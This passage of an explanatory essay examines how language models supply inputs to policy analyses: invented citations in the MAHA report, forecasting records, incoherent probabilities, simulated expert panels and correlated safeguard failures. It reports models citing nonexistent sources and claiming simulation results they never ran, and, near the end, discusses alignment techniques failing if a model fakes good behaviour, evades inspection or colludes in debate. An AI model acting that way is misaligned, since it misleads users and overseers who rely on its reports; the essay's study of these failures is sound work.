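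Overall, the models did no worse on counter-intuitive findings than on obvious ones. On the 26 harder questions, they got 69% of the counter-intuitive cases right and 68.2% of the obvious ones. But telling them to think step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious cases and by only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. With that instruction, they got 83.8% of the counter-intuitive cases right and at least 96% of the obvious ones (calculated from the published averages). This comparison is probably more relevant, since a model that writes a whole policy analysis normally reasons before it answers. The overall scores are similar because two other instructions lowered accuracy more on the obvious cases. One told the model that it was an experienced econometrician, and the other mentioned analysts who thought the policy had no effect.

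Accuracy also varied widely between models. On the counter-intuitive cases among the harder questions, GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 43.2%. Taking the most common of ten answers raised the models' average accuracy on these cases only from 69% to 71.9%, so a requester who reruns an analysis to check it will often get the same mistake again.

Some of the errors may come from how the test questions are worded. They are about what would have happened *without* the policy, so if a gun buyback reduced deaths, the correct answer is "increase". A model that answers too quickly could have the finding right and still give the wrong direction. This might explain why so many obvious cases went wrong and why step-by-step reasoning helped so much on them. The classification of cases as counter-intuitive is also somewhat uncertain, because the author made it and three human judges agreed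 with one another only moderately.

Those three people, with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine, also predicted the outcomes of all 40 policies. They got between 63% and 65% right. People therefore also misjudge the direction of a policy's effect, and on this small test they did so more often than the models did on average.

### Values without sources and sources without studies

A model that has no sourced figure for an input can write one that merely fits the sentence. It is likely to write "Industrial valves typically last 20 years" whether or not it has looked anything up, and the claim may well be true. But the valve rule passes with a 20-year lifetime and fails with 15, and a reader can't tell from the wording where the figure came from. Models are especially likely to produce probabilities this way, such as the 2% risk of a leak, because often nobody has published one.

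Asking for sources doesn't fully solve the problem. References also have a predictable form, so a model can produce one that fits the claim even if no such study exists. Invented references can be hard to spot because they tend to combine real parts.

The "Make America Healthy Again" report contains good examples. A commission led by US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published it in May 2025 with more than 500 references on the causes of childhood disease. The news outlet NOTUS checked them, and NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* lists seven that apparently did not exist. One named a real epidemiologist, Katherine Keyes, as first author of a paper in a particular issue of a real journal. She had done research on the topic, but she had not written that paper, and the issue did not contain it. (PolitiFact's *MAHA report AI fake citations* counts four invented titles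 and three misdescribed articles among the seven.)

The report stated that doctors overprescribed drugs in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases. It cited another of the seven, a paper on children's asthma drugs attributed to the lung specialist Harold Farber, who denied writing it. Farber had studied overprescribing in one Texas insurance program, with data from 2011 to 2015, but he called it "a tremendous leap of faith" to apply the results to the whole country.

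The White House replaced all seven references within a day of the story. *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025) found that two of the replacements were real studies by the same authors and the other five were entirely different. The asthma passage now cited Farber's Texas study and dropped the percentages, but it still offered the study as evidence of overprescribing in general, an interpretation Farber had already rejected. Another replacement, cited to support a claim about treating children's mental health, was a review whose author told NOTUS that it covered only adults.

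In both passages the conclusion stayed and the editors looked for something to support it. A health department spokesperson confirmed this in a way, saying that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". Deloitte did much the same when it corrected its report for the Australian government, removing invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment but leaving its recommendations unchanged. If a conclusion stays the same after its sources are removed, either it rested on other evidence or the sources were there only for appearance. In a calculation, by contrast, replacing an input normally changes the result.

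Unlike Deloitte, the White House did not disclose any use of AI. Its press secretary called the errors in the health report "formatting issues" and declined to say whether AI was used. NOTUS, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that officials spent the night removing traces of a chatbot from the document. Those traces and the invented papers make AI use very likely. The misread studies are weaker evidence, since human authors misread studies too.

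### How often models with search invent sources

Access to a search engine reduces invented sources but does not eliminate them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected the web addresses that ten AI systems cited in answers to research questions. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of the web, had no record of it. By that measure, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented, although a few may have been real pages that the archive missed.

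Systems that search in many steps and write long reports did worse on average than models that search once and answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in "deep research" mode cited about 113 web addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or roughly 15 per report. OpenAI's counterpart cited 41 and invented one or two. A long reference list therefore doesn't show that an analysis is well sourced.

This fault is easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small link-testing program and let them correct their own answers, the share of probably invented web addresses fell to between 0.4% and 1.8%. Most of the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better even without the program.

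But a link checker only confirms that a page exists. The review of adult patients would have passed, because it is a real publication and its link works. Catching that error requires comparing the claim with the source, which Furman's paper-writing system tries to do for every number and quotation.

A checker who makes this comparison can still miss an error like the one in the tariff formula. The study cited for φ was real, and it did find that tariffs affected retail prices less than import prices. To see that 0.25 was the wrong value, a checker had to know which of those prices the formula referred to.

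## How language models produce probabilities

The 2% yearly risk of a major leak is probably the hardest input in the valve example to look up, and the conclusion depends on it. If the risk without valves is 1% and the valves halve it, the rule's net benefits fall from $9.5 million to −$20.2 million. A language model will estimate such a risk on request. Researchers have compared many such estimates with what later happened, with one another and with human experts' estimates.

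### The next word and the next leak

A language model predicts the next word by giving every candidate a probability, which measures how likely that word is to come next in the text. When the model generates the sentence "there is a 2% chance of a major leak this year", the 2% refers to the chance of a leak, which can differ greatly from the probabilities the model gave to the words in the sentence.

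Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues a sentence about the toss as people would have written it may put more than 60% on the word "heads", because people write about heads more often. A model trained to give correct answers should put close to 100% on "heads", because that is always the best single guess. Wagner and Abend argue that, unless a model has had special training in estimating probabilities, users who want the 60% should ask the model to state it in its answer.

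Policy arguments nearly always use the probabilities a model writes in its answer, if only because the person asking sees nothing else. Next-word probabilities would also be awkward to use, since people can describe a major leak in hundreds of ways and an analyst would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. But a written probability, like any other unsourced input, may be only a number that sounds plausible in the sentence.

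### Forecasts that someone can check

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The questions come from data series, such as stock prices, and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The top system, built by Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

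The institute extrapolates from predictions superforecasters made in 2024, and admits that this extrapolation grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute is comparing constantly improving AI with human performance at a single point in time.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem by giving professionals and AI systems the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged that AI agents were now close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that language models couldn't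 compete with them. By then, de Neufville was working with a company that builds AI agents.

These live contests are better evidence than tests on questions whose outcomes are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims of superhuman accuracy based on such tests, because information about the outcome can leak to the model.

Someone who types a question into a chatbot may not get forecasts this good. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on its market questions. According to *The Copier Line*, a forum post (Dominus, 2026), none of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten that price. There is no market price for leaks at the depots.

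### Why a good record says little about rare harms

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a major leak at 1% and another puts it at 2%. The chance of going twenty years without a major leak is 82% if the first is right and 67% if the second is. Twenty years without one would therefore favor the first forecaster by only about 1.2 to 1.

Accuracy scores barely distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 2%. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true risk is 2%, a forecaster who says 1% scores only 0.0001 worse on average than one who says 2%. By comparison, a single forecast of 60% for an event that happens has a squared error of 0.16. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of two about every rare disaster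 and still rank first.

General skill may partly carry over, since estimating the probability of a leak also requires finding similar past cases and weighing evidence. But there are often few such cases. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that catastrophic risks from advanced AI have little precedent, that there are few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios, and that there is disagreement even about the steps that would lead to harm.

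Many inputs in risk models also aren't forecasts of a particular event. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives the example of the chance that an attacker with certain abilities breaks into a defended network. This is a rate under stated assumptions, and the outcome of a single attack is compatible with a wide range of rates.

Human forecasters face the same difficulty. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that only 38 near-term questions could be scored by mid-2025, and that the two groups did equally well on them overall. Their records so far therefore give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for the end of the century.

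### Probabilities that don't fit together

Probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another, which anyone can check without waiting for outcomes. The chances that something happens and that it doesn't must add up to 100%, and an event can't be less likely than another that implies it. A leak that kills 40 people is also a leak, so it can't be more likely than a leak of any kind.

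Probabilities can be coherent but inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of someone who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. If two probabilities contradict each other, however, at least one of them is wrong.

One test treats a model's probabilities as prices for bets. If the probabilities are incoherent, a gambler can combine bets into a "Dutch book", which makes money whatever happens. In one example, a model gave a stock's next daily return a 0.4000 chance of landing in one range and a 0.3833 chance of landing in the adjacent range. It gave the two ranges together a 0.8167 chance, although the parts add up to only 0.7833. A gambler who buys a third of a bet on each part and sells a third of a bet on the whole is certain to gain a third of the difference, about 0.011.

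In general, Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence as the largest profit a gambler can guarantee per unit staked:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event *i*, $b_i$ is the bet on it (negative for a bet against), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event *i* happens under outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The result is also the distance that at least one probability must move to make the set coherent, and none needs to move further. In the example, raising both parts by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 is enough.

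Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. They asked each model about 14 related events per combination, with each question in a separate session. All 15 models gave incoherent probabilities. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. This means GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were typically about 0.2 percentage points from a coherent set, and Mistral Small 3.2's about 20. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although accuracy varied much less than coherence.

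Incoherence was higher when events were linked. When the researchers added questions about two stocks moving together, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence rose by 0.0024, more than its baseline. Part of this rise is automatic, because adding events can never lower the measure, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly the events were connected. The tightly linked sets still produced more incoherence. The events in a policy analysis are usually linked too, as when a leak has to start, the valve has to fail and the gas has to reach the town.

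Irrelevant remarks in the prompt also increased incoherence. It rose when the requester mentioned drinking coffee that morning, and it rose more when the requester guessed 70% while admitting to knowing little about forecasting. Repeating the questions helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical across five runs. Asking about all 14 events in one request almost eliminated the incoherence. These follow-up experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, and all the questions were about stock returns.

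A second study, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), found the same remedy with questions about politics, technology and other public events. It tested three models on 30 sets of related questions. When each question had its own chat, more than half the sets contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and probability rule tested. When the questions shared a single chat, so that the model could use its earlier answers, the share fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Google's smaller model Gemma.

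Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models revise probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. They invented families of proteins, gave the models all the relevant probabilities, and then reported laboratory results one at a time. Models that had to answer immediately made large errors, while those that could reason first came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, models that couldn't run code sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly everything right when it had a programming tool. A requester who reads that an estimate comes from "10,000 simulated runs" should therefore ask for the program.

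### Repairing a contradiction

Contradictions between probabilities are easier to find than to fix. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%.

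An analyst could raise the first to 0.50, lower the second to 0.40, or set both to 0.45, which is the smallest overall change. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, setting both to 0.45 halves each error. But if they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was right and the repair makes it wrong by 0.05. The sum of the two squared errors still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, and this kind of repair never increases that sum. However, it can make an analysis that uses only the first number less accurate.

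Yuan and colleagues instead trained a small model to reconcile the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. Applied to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search, the method improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Without the written reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7%. Moving the numbers to the nearest coherent set removed every contradiction but improved accuracy by just 2.8%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from combining the evidence behind the forecasts.

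### Several totals from one model

If the inputs are incoherent, an analyst can get different totals from the same model and formula. Suppose a model answers three questions about the depots in separate chats, and the valves halve the risk in every case.

| Question to the model | Answer | Yearly risk this implies | Net benefits of the valve rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a major leak this year? | 2% | 2% | +$9.5 million |
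| How likely is it that the year's first major leak comes by day? By night? | 1.3% and 1.2% | 2.5% | +$24.4 million |
| How likely is a year without a major leak? | 98.5% | 1.5% | −$5.4 million |

The answers are invented, but differences of this size are plausible. A change of 0.2 percentage points, the average mismatch for the most coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's test, would move the net benefits by about $6 million. (Most of their events were far more likely than a leak, and mismatches may be smaller for rare ones.)

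An analyst who asks only one of the questions won't notice the problem, and someone who wants the rule to fail can ask all three, use the last answer and truthfully call it the model's estimate. Asking the questions together would probably remove the contradiction, but the model could still give the wrong risk. If the analysis multiplies the failure probabilities of several safeguards, it also needs an assumption about whether they fail independently.

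### Simulated panels of experts

Large risk models need hundreds of such inputs. These traditionally come from a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. A three-round study typically takes three or four months. Some researchers now get the estimates from language models instead, prompting them to answer as, for example, a malware specialist or an intelligence analyst.

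*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how AI could increase the harm from cyberattacks. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the estimates came from five experts, all simulated by a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

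Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the human panel on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. Multiplying estimates magnifies such gaps. If three factors are each 40% too low, their product is 78% too low. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one, and Murray and colleagues warn that their simulated totals may be too low. This warning assumes that the human estimates were closer to the truth, which nobody can check.

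The simulated experts' estimates also had a narrower spread. One model given five descriptions of a specialist doesn't produce five independent opinions, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. In some of the other scenarios, the simulated experts replaced wide, lopsided ranges of uncertainty with narrow, symmetrical ones. This lowered the average and helped produce the odd result that AI assistance reduced total harm in two scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

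Lorenz and Fritz make the best case for simulated panels. Since nobody can observe the true values of most risk inputs, they tested panels on a similar task with known answers, predicting how well AI agents had done on cybersecurity tests. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predicted and actual success rates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of about 5 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When they hid the names of the agents and tests, the panels lost most of their accuracy, so the panels had been using relevant information. In another comparison, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by almost 17.

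A simulated panel is also easy to question and rerun. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study and found that their panels put the ransom too low. The instructions gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, although the question was only about the payment. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The mistaken product, $165,000, is 70% below $550,000, which matches the largest shortfall in Murray and colleagues' comparison. They used a different model, so this could be a coincidence, but the same ambiguity may have contributed to their gap.

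Rerunning a panel also lets analysts add new evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 recent ice-sheet measurements, its estimates of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%.

The panels were much worse at stating how uncertain they were. On the tasks with known answers, their ranges of plausible values contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Discussion made the agreement look stronger than it was. It reduced the difference between simulated experts running on the same model from 2.4 percentage points per question to 0.5. Estimates from the same expert description on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore consider the spread of first-round estimates and disagreement between models better signs of uncertainty, although different models can also share errors.

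### When the probability is a word

Many analyses use a word instead of a number, and readers then have to guess which probability the word stands for. Wagner and Abend accept wording such as "likely" as a way for a model to state a probability, but note that it is unclear what a phrase like "probably heads" should correspond to.

The United Nations' climate panel uses "unlikely" for probabilities from 0% to 33%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 20% to 45%. Language models learn the word from texts that follow either convention and from many more that follow none, so a reader can easily take it to mean a different probability from the one a model uses it for.

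The mismatch can cause errors both when a model turns words into numbers and when it turns numbers into words. Suppose an engineer's report calls a major leak at the depots "unlikely" and a model enters this as 10% a year. If the valves halve the risk, the rule has net benefits of about $248 million. A reader who takes the engineer to mean 1% would reject the rule, but won't see the 10% unless it appears in the analysis. If the model instead starts with 2% and writes "unlikely" in its summary, a legislator who reads that as 20% will expect ten times as many leaks as the calculation is based on.

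## Treating linked failures as independent

Arguments about disasters often involve several safeguards. The quickest way to estimate the chance that all of them fail is to multiply their failure probabilities, but this works only if the failures are independent. If they are linked, the true chance can be many times higher, even when each probability is correct.

### When probabilities can be multiplied

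Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Tosses of a fair coin are independent, so the chance of two heads in a row is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) defines events A and B as independent if and only if the probability of both equals the probability of A times the probability of B.

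Multiplication also works for linked events, as long as each probability takes the earlier failures into account:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

The mistake is to use P(B), the overall chance that safeguard B fails, instead of P(B | A), the chance that B fails given that safeguard A has already failed. This mistake is easy to make because test records usually cover one device at a time and so provide only P(B).

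A common cause is one condition that makes several safeguards fail together. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes three ways this can happen: the safeguards may share equipment, such as a power supply; they may be in the same room, where one fire can reach them all; or the same people may have designed, installed or maintained them.

Failures can also be linked without any such event, because some situations are hard for every safeguard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the formula for two checks that each miss some share of problems:

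$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b, t)$$

Here *b* and *t* are the two checks' chances of missing a given problem, *E* is the average over all problems, and the covariance measures how much the two chances rise and fall together. Suppose half of all leaks are slow and each safeguard misses 1% of those, while the other half are sudden and each misses 19%. Each safeguard then misses 10% of leaks on average. Even if nothing else connects the safeguards, 1.8% of leaks get past two of them and 0.34% get past three, compared with the 1% and 0.1% found by multiplying the average miss rates.

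### Three safeguards and one power supply

Suppose a fictional chemical plant near a city stores far more toxic gas than the forty depots. One of its tanks will overheat once during the plant's life. An automatic valve, a cooling pump and a water curtain are each supposed to prevent a disaster on their own, and each fails 1 time in 10. If all three fail, the harm is $10 billion. For $50 million the company could switch to a harmless substitute, which would remove the hazard. (The example ignores discounting.)

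An analyst who assumes independence gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The expected loss is then $10 million, so the analyst rejects the substitute.

But all three safeguards run on the same electricity supply, and there is a 2% chance that it is down when they are needed. Their test records already include power cuts, so each still fails 1 time in 10 overall. If *q* is the chance that a safeguard fails while the power is on, then 0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.1, and *q* is about 0.0816. The chance that all three fail is therefore

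$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0816^3 \approx 0.0205$$

The expected loss rises to about $205 million, and the substitute is now worth four times its cost. Someone who checked the three failure rates against the test records would find nothing wrong, because each is still 10%. The difference is that once one safeguard has failed, a second fails 27% of the time, and once two have failed, the third fails 77% of the time.

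A common cause with a probability of about 0.4%, rather than 2%, is enough to change the verdict, because the expected loss then reaches $50 million. An analyst who rejects the substitute is therefore assuming that nothing with a chance above roughly 1 in 240 could disable all three safeguards. Few people would state that assumption in a report without checking it, but an analyst who multiplies 0.1 three times makes it implicitly.

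The same error can affect a scenario in which several steps must all happen before any harm occurs. If five steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. If the first step has a 50% chance but each step makes the next more likely, so that every later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 20%.

### What is possible when nobody knows the links

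Sometimes an analyst has a failure rate for each safeguard and no information about how the failures are linked. The rates alone still limit the answer. For *n* safeguards with failure probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

$$\max\left(0,\; \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{all fail}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

At the chemical plant, the chance that all three safeguards fail must be between 0 and 0.1. It is 0 if all three never fail at once, and 0.1 if they always fail together. The expected loss is therefore between $0 and $1 billion. Assuming independence gives $10 million, which is very close to the bottom of that range, so it is a poor choice for someone who doesn't know how the failures are linked.

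### The beta factor

To narrow the range, an analyst needs to estimate how strongly the failures are linked. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the development of methods for this because common causes can cancel the benefit of backup equipment.

The simplest method uses one number, the beta factor (β). ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines it as the share of a component's failure rate that comes from the common cause. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*, then approximately

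$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n$$

The first term is the chance that a common cause disables all the safeguards, and the second is the chance that they all fail separately. In the plant example, power cuts account for 0.02 of each safeguard's 0.1 probability of failure, so β is 20%. Other values of β give the following results.

| β | Chance that all three fail | Expected loss | Is the $50 million substitute worth it? |
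|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0010 | $10 million | No |
| 2% | 0.0029 | $29 million | No |
| 5% | 0.0059 | $59 million | Yes |
| 10% | 0.0107 | $107 million | Yes |
| 20% | 0.0205 | $205 million | Yes |
| 100% | 0.1000 | $1 billion | Yes |

The beta factor method is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it can therefore overstate the risk if some components would survive. It is still the usual choice, which a literature review co-written by Punnekkat attributes to its inclusion in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. Engineers have also adapted it to cases with little failure data, such as software in digital control systems (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022, *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*).

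American nuclear plants have enough data to measure how often failures are linked. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, report that from 1997 to 2015, an average of about 2% of failures in pairs of matching components disabled both through a shared cause. In groups of three, about 0.5% of failures disabled all three that way. Both figures were roughly half those for 1991 to 2005.

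Shared failures matter even when they make up only 2% of the total. Of 100 failures in a pair of pumps, 98 affect one pump and 2 affect both. Each pump therefore fails about 51 times, and 2 of those failures are shared, so β is about 4%. With independent failures, two pumps that each fail 1 time in 1,000 would fail together 1 time in a million. With the shared cause, they fail together about 1 time in 25,000, or 40 times as often. For a given β, this ratio grows as the individual parts become more reliable.

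The figures also vary widely around the averages. The highest in the report, about 15% for pairs, is for extreme conditions clogging the moving screens that keep debris out of a plant's water intake. One storm can send debris to every screen at once. With the average figures for groups of three, the chemical plant's expected loss would be about $27 million, and the substitute would still not be worth its price. With the figures for clogged screens, the loss would be at least $61 million, and the substitute would be worth buying.

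Neither figure applies directly to the chemical plant. The nuclear data cover components of the same type, and a valve has less in common with a water curtain than one pump has with another. On the other hand, nuclear operators look for common causes and try to remove them, which may be partly why such failures have become rare. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and they worry that there are now too few failures to estimate the links well.

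### When one failure is enough

Assuming independence doesn't always make a hazard look smaller. Suppose a tank has three seals, each of which fails 1 time in 10, and gas escapes if any one of them fails. If the failures are independent, the chance of an escape is

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

If a hard frost with a 2% chance breaks all three seals, and each still fails 1 time in 10 overall, the chance falls to

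$$1 - 0.98 \times (1 - 0.0816)^3 \approx 0.241$$

The seals fail just as often as before, but more of their failures now coincide, so there are more occasions when no seal fails. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk here. An analyst needs to know how many failures it takes to cause harm before calling the assumption cautious or optimistic.

The links don't matter for some calculations. The average number of failed seals is 0.3 in both cases, and an analyst who adds up the expected deaths at forty depots gets the right total whether or not the leaks are linked. But links do change the chance that many depots leak in the same year.

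### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The best-known test of whether separate work produces independent failures comes from software. In multi-version programming, several teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be extremely rare. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), suspected that people make the same mistakes on hard problems even when they work separately. Engineers had already seen supposedly independent hardware fail together. The paper mentions an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected a system and both its backups.

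Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work among themselves. Each program had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent (calculated from their published statistic). On two tests, eight programs failed.

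Programs from both universities failed on the same tests, so the failures didn't come from one university's teaching. Several students made the same subtle geometry errors, such as checking for only one of the two angles that three points on a straight line can form. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program.

Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small program, and they concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

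Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations they tried, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. Over the next million tests, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

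That excess, a factor of 3.7, is misleadingly low compared with the factor of ten in 1986, because one very poor program failed 10,469 tests and alone accounts for about three-quarters of the coincidences that independence predicts. When Ron and colleagues looked at each programming language separately, programs failed together between 17 and 155 times as often as predicted.

Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. The same error appeared in all three languages and with several of the tools.

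Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, and a group of three that voted failed 131, about two-thirds fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the published failure rates imply that groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures, a reduction of more than 99.9%.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of twelve models, most of them older or smaller, on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of that gain. Changing the instructions, even by asking for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference. The programs also failed together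 more often on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones, which is a bad sign for anyone relying on several models to analyze a rare disaster.

### Safety techniques for AI

The safeguards problem also arises in disputes about AI policy. Some AI developers describe their safety plans as defense in depth, stacking several imperfect protections so that one may catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the protections failing independently. With ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent and 1 in 10 if they always happen together.

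Dung and Mai then considered seven techniques for alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and seven general conditions that might cause them to fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to today's training methods: rewarding answers that human raters prefer, rewarding answers that another AI system prefers, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three share almost all of their failure conditions. Each might fail if AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps, if a model learns early in training to fake good behavior, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

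Other techniques overlap less. In AI debate, two systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. This may expose a deceptive model, but it could fail if the systems collude. Representation engineering detects and alters patterns inside a model. A model that learned early to deceive might evade it, but collusion isn't a problem because only one system is involved. Dung and Mai think the two techniques together would cover almost all of the seven conditions, if researchers can make debate work in practice.

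They call their analysis exploratory. They judged which conditions could defeat which technique, but did not estimate how likely any condition is, or how likely a technique is to fail under a given condition. Their analysis is a good reason to reject 1 in 10 billion, but it doesn't support 1 in 10 or any particular number in between.

It also leaves intact their own strong case for using several layers of protection, because no single technique is reliable enough. In the chemical plant example, the chance of disaster is 0.1 with one safeguard, 0.0265 with two, 0.0205 with three and 0.0200 with four. The first backup helps a great deal, but no number of similar backups can bring the risk below the 2% chance of a power cut.

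A different kind of backup can reduce the risk. Suppose the company replaces the water curtain with a hand-operated valve that fails 1 time in 5 but needs no electricity. If the valve fails independently of the other safeguards, the chance of disaster falls to 0.0265 × 0.2 = 0.0053, about a quarter of what it was, even though the valve fails twice as often as the water curtain. Dung and Mai similarly argue that in research, a technique that fails under unusual conditions often deserves priority over a more dependable one that fails when all the others do.

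### Whether language models make this mistake unprompted

Researchers have tested whether AI-written programs fail independently. A language model asked for the chance that several safeguards all fail could plausibly assume that the failures are independent when nobody has mentioned independence, but researchers do not appear to have published a direct test of this.

The closest work, *ANCHOR* (2026), shows that two factors that both tend to accompany the same hidden cause occur together more often than the product of their probabilities suggests, and that multiplying the probabilities anyway can lead to overconfident conclusions. This result does not show how often models make that mistake.

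A model may treat linked failures as independent because a question about three safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10 looks like a textbook exercise, and those usually state or assume independence. People can also introduce the mistake by asking about each safeguard in a separate chat. They will get three general failure rates, because nothing in each chat indicates that the other safeguards have failed. Multiplying those rates in a spreadsheet then adds an assumption of independence that wasn't in the model's answers. Andrews and Sarkar found that one model's probabilities contradicted one another more when events were linked, which also suggests a weakness, although their test didn't involve this mistake.

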